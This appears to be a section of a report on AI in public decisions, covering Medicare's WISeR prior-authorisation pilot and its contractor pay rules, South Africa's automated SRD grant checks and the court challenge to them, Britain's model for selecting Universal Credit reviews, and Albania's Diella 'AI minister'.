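- If independent auditors had verified the system, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable. People could still challenge it by pointing to a specific flaw.

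The rule on updates would fill a gap in Bicakci's design. A hash changes completely whether an engineer corrects a typo in the prompt or replaces the model. It shows that something has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters to applicants.

Caputo would base court review on audits because asking agencies to explain AI decisions encourages them to give reasons that had nothing to do with the outcome. The tests on loan decisions and clinical trials support that concern. But an audit describes how a system performs across many cases, so a model that decides 97% of claims correctly might well pass. A person whose claim was among the other 3% would then face a presumption that the system was reasonable. The dossier would help them find general weaknesses in the system, but to show what went wrong in their own case, they would still need the record of that decision and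 a chance to rerun it.

The argument also depends on the cost of auditing, which Caputo expects to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems because auditors can reuse a good test across many decisions. Caputo concedes that if the cost grows just as fast, the dossier will only add paperwork.

Suppliers may also resist handing over what an auditor needs. Caputo would have them submit trade secrets to the court in confidence, much as the CJEU prescribed for credit scores. Caputo also would not let an agency decide people's rights with a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it.

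## Medicare's AI-assisted approval of treatments

Since January 2026, six technology companies have helped decide which treatments Medicare will pay for in six US states. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Outsiders know little about how the companies' software works, but the rule for paying the companies is public. A company earns money when it refuses a treatment and Medicare ends up not paying for it.

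The pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, plans to run it until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect 6.4 million people.

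WISeR covers only traditional Medicare, in which the government insures people directly. Its doctors have usually treated patients first and billed afterwards, while private Medicare plans often require approval in advance. In HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026), Mary Langley, a retiree, says she paid more for traditional Medicare because she didn't want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies".

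### From a request to a refusal

The pilot began with 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds. In April CMS postponed two of them, including deep brain stimulation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Emergency care is exempt.

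CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how a contractor handles a request:

1. The doctor sends in the patient's records, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims.
2. The contractor checks that the patient, the doctor and the treatment fall under the pilot. If essential details are missing, it dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
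3. Software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules.
4. If the records meet the rules, the contractor approves the treatment for 120 days.
5. If they don't, one of the contractor's clinicians must review the request and confirm this before the contractor refuses it.
6. The contractor normally sends its decision within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient.

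A doctor can also treat the patient without asking. The contractor then reviews the records before Medicare pays, and the doctor may get nothing.

The contractors describe their software only in general terms. According to *Clinical Decision Support WISeR Ecosystem*, Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, automates the intake of requests and uses AI to summarise the medical records and compare them with guidelines. Clinicians handle complex or borderline cases. Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program* reports that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, uses software from the data company Palantir. Neither description would help a doctor predict which details in a patient's file will lead to a refusal.

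A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail and tell the doctor how to resubmit the request or argue the case by phone with one of the contractor's clinicians. There is no limit on resubmissions. The letter does not have to mention what the software recommended. If it cites a missing scan, the patient learns which coverage rule the file failed to meet, but not whether a clinician noticed the scan was missing or accepted the software's finding.

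A formal appeal is harder because patients and doctors can appeal only against a refused claim for payment. The doctor must first provide the treatment and bill Medicare, so someone has to risk paying for it. A patient who goes without the treatment cannot appeal.

### What a refusal earns

Under CMS's guide, a contractor's payment for a refusal is:

$$\text{payment}=B\times(1-d)\times 0.25\times q$$

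B is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in the region gets the treatment, excluding the patient's own share. The discount d is the proportion of claims for that treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the contractor does not profit from savings that would have happened anyway. The last factor, q, depends on a quality score for accuracy and speed. It is 100% for a score of at least 85, 95% for 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower. The current guide sets the contractor's share of savings at 25%, though some earlier accounts put it at up to 20%.

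If a treatment cost Medicare $1,000 and the discount were 4%, a contractor with the highest quality score would earn $240 for refusing it, and one with the lowest score would earn $216. Neither contractor would earn anything for approving it.

The contractor loses the $240 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if an appeal succeeds. Its income therefore depends on how many people challenge a refusal. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* cites limited data on American insurers in general, in which people appealed only 7% of refused claims but won two-thirds of those appeals. The table applies that success rate to 100 refusals of the hypothetical treatment.

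| Refusals challenged | Refusals reversed | Contractor's pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | About 5 | $22,880 |
| 30 | 20 | $19,200 |
| 60 | 40 | $14,400 |
| 90 | 60 | $9,600 |

A reversal also costs the contractor staff time. If that time costs $60, refusing a doubtful request still pays better than approving it as long as the chance of a reversal is below 80%. At 80%, the contractor's expected earnings of $48 (a fifth of $240) equal its expected staff cost of $48 (four-fifths of $60).

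The quality score does little to change this. A contractor that correctly refuses 100 requests and has a top score earns $24,000. If it wrongly refuses another 12 requests, nobody challenges those refusals, and its score drops to the lowest band, it earns $24,192 (112 × $216).

The contractor also keeps its payment for a refusal when the patient gives up. If a patient waits five months before asking again, the contractor keeps the payment for the first refusal even if the new request is approved. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, offered to pay for his own spinal injection after repeated refusals, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. When a patient does pay, Medicare receives no bill, so the refusal still counts as a saving.

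CMS's own actuary warned that contractors would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the rules discourage wrong refusals, because the contractor bears the cost of every repeat request and gets no extra pay for refusing it again. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold pay from a contractor or remove it from the pilot. The threat of removal could matter more than the quality score, because a contractor could lose years of income. Doctors have the opposite incentive under traditional Medicare, since they earn more by treating more.

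Resubmission also seems to be a much stronger check than the 7% figure suggests. In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at the first attempt and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both rates describe the same requests, doctors overturned 22 of every 38 initial refusals. At that rate, the contractor in the invented example would earn an average of about $101 per initial refusal and spend about $35 of it on reversals. Refusing would still be profitable, though much less so than if nobody had objected.

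### What the released records show

EFF asked CMS for records on 29 January 2026 and sued two months later (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2026). EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September and more than 800 in October. The records include the contracts, which CMS had declined to release despite requests from Congress, and letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors about problems in the first three months.

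Hanson quotes the letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The table combines them with approval figures. The Washington figure comes from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*.

| Contractor and state | Approvals | Problems CMS raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 47% of decisions up to 30 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
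| Cohere Health, Texas | 62% at first, 84% after review | No letter among those released |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | – | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | – | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients, as CMS learned in late February |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Planned to approve everything at first | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline of 5 February |

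The approval rates for Washington and Texas are not strictly comparable because the Washington figure may include repeat requests. According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months.

The same pay rule applies to all six contractors, so it cannot explain the differences between them. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, even though this would earn it nothing.

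Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and told CMS that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, but said these had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS began the pilot six months after announcing it and refused to delay, and this rush explains much of the disorder. But whatever the cause, a patient whose letter gives no reason for the decision has no stated reason to dispute.

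The three-day limit covers only the contractors' own work, so some of the delay does not count against them. Doctors also need a tracking number for the bill, and the regional claims processor can take 24 to 36 hours to create it, according to CMS's guide. One doctor in Ohio complained of waiting more than six weeks for a number. In Washington, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks.

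Richard Badalamente, an 88-year-old who looks after his wife, asked for a spinal injection in early February. Virtix initially refused, and while he waited he went from one cane to two and then to a walker. Virtix later reversed its decision, and he had the injection in late April. Virtix said that it decides within "a few days" and that doctors cause delays by leaving out documents or being slow to challenge refusals. In Oklahoma, where Humata Health is the contractor, cattle farmer Bill Curry spent ten hours traveling for one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

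EFF's lawsuit revealed that CMS knew about these problems within weeks and was pressing the contractors to fix them. But the lawsuit has been a slow method of oversight, since patients were waiting in February and the letters about their cases came out in October. A public-records lawsuit can also obtain only records that the agency holds, and it gives EFF no power to change a decision. EFF had asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but after its September release it still described the contractors' AI systems as an open question. EFF also cannot question officials under oath in this kind of case, as the scholars who challenged the humanities cancellations could.

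### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

CMS has good reason to look for waste. The services in the pilot cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, and $10.3 billion of it went to skin substitutes, according to figures from the health research group KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. CMS also points out that WISeR does not change the coverage rules, so a correct refusal only stops a payment that Medicare should not make.

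The figures on skin substitutes support action on those products, but they aren't evidence that doctors were giving too many spinal injections. Medicare could also have dealt with a ninefold rise in spending per service by paying less for skin substitutes, without reviewing anyone's treatment.

The best evidence on the pilot's effect comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which the medical journal JAMA published in October 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that they used more than 310 million patient records and compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country. The comparison matters because injections might have become less common everywhere for some other reason. They set the first six months of the pilot against the two years before it:

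- Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0%, or about 110 a month in the average pilot state, from a level of roughly 730 in their data.
- The other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%, or about 56 a month.

Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in the use of services that did not yet need approval, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The pilot therefore probably caused the fall in service use.

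Refusals account for only part of the fall. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and some patients were still waiting in June for treatment they would get in July. The fall also does not measure Medicare's total savings. KFF Health News reported that a New Jersey doctor described a patient who went to hospital for more expensive care before approval for a back procedure arrived.

Neprash said the key question they cannot yet answer is whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". To find out, CMS could give independent doctors a sample of approved and refused requests, without revealing the decisions, and ask which they would have approved. It could also follow the patients who were refused to learn how many ended up in hospital or unable to walk. A contractor would report the same saving whether the injections it refused were useless or necessary, so the number of refusals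 cannot answer this question.

### Does a clinician's review make the decision human?

Magnuson's doctors asked for his injection three times, and Virtix refused each time. After the third refusal, he came to believe AI had decided on its own. In BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, he recalls asking, "It's a bot?" Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal. Magnuson had no way to check whether one had, or for how long.

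Cohere states that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even if this is true, the software can still play a large part in refusals. Suppose that software approves 60 of 100 requests and passes the other 40 to a clinician, who refuses 30. The clinician had no chance to refuse any of the first 60, even if some were doubtful. If the software fails to recognise a sound request, the patient gets treatment only if the clinician notices. The clinician also knows that the software did not approve any of the files in the queue. Ms Marsh's housing officer was in much the same position with the refusal queue.

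Experiments suggest that clinicians often miss such errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they were told came from AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Reading a scan is harder than checking whether a file contains a required document, so WISeR's clinicians may do better. But a supervisor at an Oklahoma clinic told KFF Health News that reviewers had asked for images that were already in the file.

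How often reviewers overrule software also depends on where they work, as the contrast between Poland's clerks and the judges who used a risk tool showed. CMS has not published how often WISeR's clinicians overrule the software. House members complained in a June letter to the agency that it had released no comprehensive data on the pilot, according to the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026).

Workload may determine how carefully reviewers check each case. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from a company that serves health plans, Knight describes reviewers who study the complex cases, glance at the rest and approve those as a batch. The system then records the same kind of entry, a name and a time, whether the reviewer studied the case or only glanced at it.

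In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human review can make matters worse, because the promise of review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed system without fixing it, while the reviewer gets the blame for errors. Green wants the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of review. He thinks the public and its representatives should then be able to reject the proposal.

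His argument fits WISeR in one important respect. CMS lists human review first among its safeguards against wrong refusals, but the clinicians work for the contractor, which earns nothing from approvals. Even if a clinician ignored the software completely, the review would not be independent of the pay rule.

One can reply that Green's evidence supports better review but does not show that review is useless. EFF doubts that a human in the loop is enough, and thinks much depends on whether clinicians have time to evaluate requests and authority to overrule the software. CMS could measure both by requiring contractors to log the software's recommendation, the time the clinician spent and the final decision. Its auditors could also insert files with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the clinicians catch. Without the rule, a contractor could also issue refusals straight from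 its software, as Innovaccer did with approvals. Green could accept all this and still object that CMS should have run such tests before the launch.

In Texas, people did correct many refusals, but only after the patient's own doctor had objected or sent more evidence. That doctor knows the patient and has a reason to persist, which the contractor's clinician lacks. However, the work is unpaid, and doctors in Washington told Fu that it had shifted costs onto their staff. CMS's exemption for reliable doctors should reduce the burden. It frees them from review for at least a year if they make at least 10 requests and the contractor approves 90% of them. Contractors may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health set it at 80%, according to its *WISeR Model*.

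### Who decides, and what Congress has done

The regional processors still formally approve or refuse claims. But in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS had "effectively" transferred the decisions to the contractors, because the processors must follow the contractors' decisions. The processor's name on a refused claim is therefore a poor guide to who decided, as was the acting chairman's signature on the humanities letters.

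GAO considered whether CMS should have sent the plan to Congress before it took effect, as the law requires for rules that substantially affect people outside government. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, replied that its announcement was only guidance, that taking part was voluntary and that coverage had not changed. GAO rejected this argument. The technology companies had volunteered, but doctors in the six states could only choose between seeking approval in advance and having the contractor review their claims afterwards. Previously, people had manually reviewed fewer than 1% of Medicare claims.

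GAO also reasoned that a new decision-maker, with new software and pay that depends on reducing spending, could reach different decisions even under the same coverage rules. It drew partly on a 1982 case in which an appeals court held that home health agencies lost something substantial when the government required them to deal with intermediaries. GAO did not find that any contractor had wrongly refused treatment, and it noted that the pilot's effects were still unclear.

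The finding let opponents in the Senate force a vote on repeal, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines not to take up the resolution. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, so some Republicans opposed the pilot too. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

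The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. CMS may extend the pilot to more services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the candidates. Waiting several weeks for these services could do far more harm than it does to a patient with back pain, and a successful appeal might come too late to help.

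## Benefit checks in South Africa and Britain: appeals and secret criteria

About 8 million South Africans receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (roughly US$23) a month to adults who cannot support themselves. Automated checks of bank accounts and official databases largely determine who gets it. In January 2025 a High Court judge declared those checks unconstitutional, and the government appealed. Britain's welfare department is testing a model that only helps choose which claims staff should review, but the department keeps some of the model's criteria secret.

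### How the South African grant is vetted

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The judgment, the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants:

1. The applicant fills in an online form, declares that they have too little money, and answers questions about how they get by.
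2. Software looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. An entry may mean that the person has another source of support.
3. A bank check adds up the money that came into the applicant's account that month. Commercial banks do this under contract, as May (2026), in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*, reports.
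4. If the total is more than R624, SASSA refuses the grant. If the databases and the bank check disagree, SASSA follows the bank check.

The R624 limit has not changed since August 2022. It is now below the food poverty line of R855, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

The bank check cannot show what a deposit was for. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral and then applies for the grant. The table adds invented figures to this example.

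| Deposit in one month | Amount | Counted by the bank check | Counted under the High Court's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay from a regular cleaning job | R400 | R400 | R400 |
| One transfer from her brother for the funeral | R1,500 | R1,500 | R0 |
| A neighbour's wages, because he has no account | R900 | R900 | R0 |
| Total | R2,800 | R2,800 | R400 |

Her brother's transfer alone would have put her over the limit, even if she paid the undertaker the next day. If she sent R700 of it to her unemployed husband to pay for the food, the same money could disqualify him too.

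SASSA could explain this refusal accurately in one sentence, by telling her that more than R624 had entered her account. The check counts money that was never her income, which is a different error from Robodebt's averaging, which assigned real pay to the wrong fortnights.

### Why the number of recipients fell

Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) says the grant reached 16 million people at first and only 5.6 million by 2022, and attributes the fall to the updated digital application process. Both numbers appear in the judgment, but the first is everyone who benefited in the grant's early stages, while the second is the approvals in April 2022 alone. The monthly figures give a better comparison.

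| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Approvals and applications both almost halved between March and April 2022, and SASSA approved the same share of applications in both months. The bank and database checks had also been part of the system since 2020, so they probably did not directly cause most of the drop in approvals.

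New regulations that April made online applications compulsory and cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and either change could have kept people from applying. The limit rose to R624 in August 2022, after the campaign group Black Sash went to court. By March 2023 applications had recovered to 14 million, although people still had to apply online. This suggests that the lower limit, or the disruption of the changeover, reduced applications in April more than the online rule did.

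The online rule can still exclude many people. Campaigners say about 14% of eligible people have no internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). That would be about 2.6 million of the 18.3 million people the government estimates have incomes below the limit. The fall in the share approved, from 69% to 59%, is also better evidence against the checks than the fall from 16 million to 5.6 million, though different people may have been applying by then.

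### The High Court's ruling and the government's case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants brought the case. Judge Leonard Twala agreed with the government that a programme on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and waste. He held that the safeguards must be reasonable and fair, and that officials may not save money by using them to exclude eligible people.

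He defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular payments to which the person has a legal right. A one-off transfer from a brother is neither. SASSA may still ask applicants about gifts, but it may not treat every gift as income.

Twala rejected both automated checks. Both sides accepted that the government databases were out of date, and he called it absurd to expect applicants to correct them. SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports, and Twala found that it ignored why money was deposited and the fact that some families share an account.

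The National Treasury presented most of the government's defence. It argued that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably, and that without a means test the grant would go to people who did not need it. It also said that online applications were quicker and cheaper, that people could borrow a phone, and that a broader appeal process could correct mistakes.

The Treasury is right that benefit applicants' own declarations are weak evidence, but it went too far in claiming that the bank check catches every illegitimate claim, since someone with a good cash income would pass. The applicants in the court case had proposed that, if the judge would not strike down the bank check altogether, SASSA should have to disregard the results until it fixed specific faults, such as counting the same money twice within a household. Judge Twala instead declared the rule behind the check invalid.

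The Treasury also warned that excluding loans and gifts from income could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. Twala considered the government's estimates speculative, and the R60 billion figure looks high. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, R48 billion more than the 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion. But even that increase would more than double the budget.

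A government that can't afford to pay everyone has to ration the grant. It could do so openly, with a lower limit or a smaller payment, and defend that choice in public. Twala left the government little scope to do this, because he also held that the limit and the payment were too low. His objection to rationing through faulty checks is stronger, since those checks don't pick out the people who need the money least. Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice says in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the barriers came after the Treasury set the budget. That timing supports Twala's finding about their purpose, though a government worried about fraud might have acted in the same order.

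### Appeals that repeat the check

The woman in the example could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding with the undertaker's invoice. But the regulations did not let applicants submit new evidence on appeal, and the online application had given her nowhere to upload it.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the court hearing in August 2026, the campaigners' lawyers cited a 99% rejection rate for appeals and a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases. If an appeal tribunal looks at the same bank total as SASSA and cannot consider an invoice, it will nearly always reach the same result, so the 99% rejection rate is not evidence that the original decisions were right.

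A 2021 report that the campaigners cited in the High Court gives a similar estimate of wrongful exclusions, 35%. The estimate is based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, so it is weaker evidence than a check of individual refusals would be.

Appealing also takes persistence. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* explains that applicants must file a separate appeal for each monthly payment of R370 that SASSA refuses, and that the tribunal takes 60 to 90 days. By the time it decides an appeal about January, SASSA may have refused February, March and April as well. After the tribunal's decision, the applicant has 180 days to ask the High Court for a review.

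In the High Court, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala ordered the government to accept new evidence and to let people apply at SASSA offices. His order kept online appeals, so someone without internet access might still struggle to appeal.

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because the case was complex and serious, according to *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance joined as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers arguments. It cited a data protection law that limits purely automated decisions and guarantees human intervention and clear explanations. Twala had instead relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

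The appeal court had not ruled by late November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is delaying its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### Britain's test of a model that selects claims

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff ask selected claimants to prove that their details are correct. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues wrote in *Targeted Case Reviews* (2023) that a risk-based system assessed every claim older than six months and suggested which to review, but that it was unclear how the system worked.

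In November 2026 the DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model on live claims to help select Universal Credit claims for review. A spokesperson says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that staff will always make the decisions on selected cases. The department also says that some of the criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

The DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The reviews had saved an estimated £581 million by then, 11% more than expected, and the department now puts total savings at £1.7 billion.

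Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, object that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The National Audit Office gives a similar figure, 20% for 2024–25, and says it was lower than the DWP expected. So about four in five of the people reviewed have correct claims. But the 20% figure predates the disclosed test, and a better model might spare some of these people a review.

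To find out whether the model helps, the DWP would also need to review a random group of claims. If reviewers found errors in 15% of the random claims and 21% of those the model selected, using the model would uncover 60 more incorrect claims per 1,000 reviews. If both rates were 21%, the model would be no better than random selection.

The random group would also help with the critics' other concern, that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department's own analysis of a model for benefit advances found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A model that learns from past reviews can repeat such a pattern, because officials find more errors in the groups they check most. Random reviews would show how common errors are in each group.

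Parliament has had trouble getting such figures. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied on 22 October that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. Her answer can be accurate even if a model selects claims for review, because the DWP's *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments* states that claim reviews are not fraud investigations.

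### Must the criteria stay secret?

The DWP has not published a full argument for secrecy, but a reasonable version has five steps:

1. Some claimants want money to which they are not entitled.
2. If the department publishes its criteria, those people will find out what triggers a review.
3. They can then change what the department knows about them, without giving up the money or the circumstances that disqualify them.
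4. The department has no other good way to catch them.
5. The resulting loss is greater than the benefit of openness to honest claimants and the public.

The first two steps are plausible, but whether the third is plausible depends on the fact. The DWP has not said which facts its model uses, so the examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Fact | Could a claimant fake it? | Likely effect of publishing it |
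| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings the claimant reports from self-employment | Often | Cheats report a figure that avoids the trigger |
| Savings in a bank account | Partly, by moving the money to a relative | Some people hide savings and others declare them |
| Pay reported by an employer | Usually only with the employer's help | Little change |
| Age or nationality | Hardly ever | Nobody can avoid the trigger |

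Secrecy makes most sense for exact thresholds on facts that claimants report themselves. South Africa's R624 limit is public, and anyone who knows about the bank check can avoid it by asking to be paid in cash. Honest applicants have less reason to find this out than people trying to cheat, and may learn of the check only after money for a funeral has counted against them.

The third step mostly fails for age, disability and nationality. The public has the most reason to want disclosure about these facts, because they raise the greatest concern about bias.

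The DWP could reply that publication would still do harm. A claimant can't change her age, but if she learns that the department rarely reviews people over 50, she may decide it's safe to hide some income. This argument for secrecy still depends on the fourth step, though not the third. The department could weaken the fourth step by reviewing some claims at random, so that no group could assume it wouldn't be checked.

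The Department for Work and Pensions already publishes some triggers. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, it announced that, under a separate power, it has told banks to flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or long stays abroad. It still expects the checks to save £1.2 billion by 2030/31, so publishing general criteria evidently doesn't make a check useless, though precise thresholds might be more sensitive. A flag also doesn't settle anyone's entitlement, whereas in South Africa the bank's result can.

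Where criteria really are easy to exploit, the DWP could disclose them in confidence to an auditor or a court, much as the CJEU proposed for trade secrets in credit scoring. An auditor could compare the model with random selection, check how often the model picks correct claims from each group, and publish the results without the thresholds. *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, makes the more modest request that the department report annually on how often it uses its new powers over banks and other institutions, and with what effect.

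Confidential disclosure would help individual claimants less. An auditor can find that a model treats disabled people fairly on average without explaining why it picked one disabled man. A judge could look into his case, but the claimant would first need a reason to go to court, and a letter that only asks for documents doesn't give him one.

### Is being selected a decision?

There is a reasonable case that the DWP owes claimants no explanation for choosing their claims for review. Selection does not stop or reduce anyone's benefit. People who receive public money can expect checks, and a ticket inspector does not have to explain why he started at one end of the train. If a review finds an overpayment, the claimant had no right to that money, regardless of why the department reviewed her claim.

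But an inspector's check takes seconds, while a Universal Credit claimant has to gather evidence and wait, knowing that the review could reduce her payments or close her claim. According to Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, the department says it will recover overpayments and, where appropriate, seek penalties or prosecution. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of people to go through these reviews in the coming years.

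Selection also determines whose mistakes are found. Suppose two claimants make the same error and the model picks only one of them, because of her nationality. A staff member correctly decides that she must repay the money, while the other claimant keeps it. The promise that staff decide every case does not address her complaint, because no staff member decided to leave the other claimant alone.

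Selection is therefore a decision in its own right, even though it isn't an allocation of money. It calls for an explanation, but a shorter one than a refusal does. The DWP could write:

> We used a computer model to help choose your claim for review. The main reason was the information we hold about your earnings. We have not decided that anything is wrong.

This would reveal little to a cheat, though people could compare letters and work out some of the pattern. An auditor could run counterfactual tests on a sample of files to check that earnings really were the main reason.

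An honest claimant could use the letter to correct the department's information before it did any harm. That information is sometimes wrong through no fault of hers. The Public Accounts Committee reports that, after issuing flawed guidance, the DWP incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid and wrongly pursued some of them for debts. The department expects to take about two years to find everyone affected.

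## Albania's AI minister and the question of who answers for a machine

While Britain's welfare department promises that staff will decide every case its model selects, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system would take over public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government work. He gave the system, called Diella ("sun" in Albanian), the title of minister. More than a year later Diella was still not awarding contracts, but the announcement had led to a court case about who would be responsible if it did.

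### From chatbot to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. On screen it appears as a woman in traditional dress.

Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Diella would oversee all public tenders and choose the winners, according to Anticor.world (2025). Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had not explained who would supervise the system or how it would prevent manipulation.

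In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, Rama also makes the more modest claim that the government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Software that picks every winner needs much stronger safeguards than software that checks paperwork for the officials who decide. The government's statements left it unclear which it was building.

Diella's role in tenders was still unclear in September 2026, when the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) looked into it. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Reida Kashta, who heads the public procurement agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service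 with a human face and a name.

The government credits Diella with more than 3 million exchanges with the public and with helping to issue over 160,000 official documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The newest version handles about 20,000 exchanges a day. These figures describe its work as a chatbot, which does not involve choosing between competing companies.

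In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system in which a central body will help state institutions buy what they need. The news site Albeu reported that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will hold a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer need to collect paperwork for every bid. A second AI system, Gjoni, will join Diella. Rama still wants AI to run the whole process eventually, according to 24 Ore's *Rama*.

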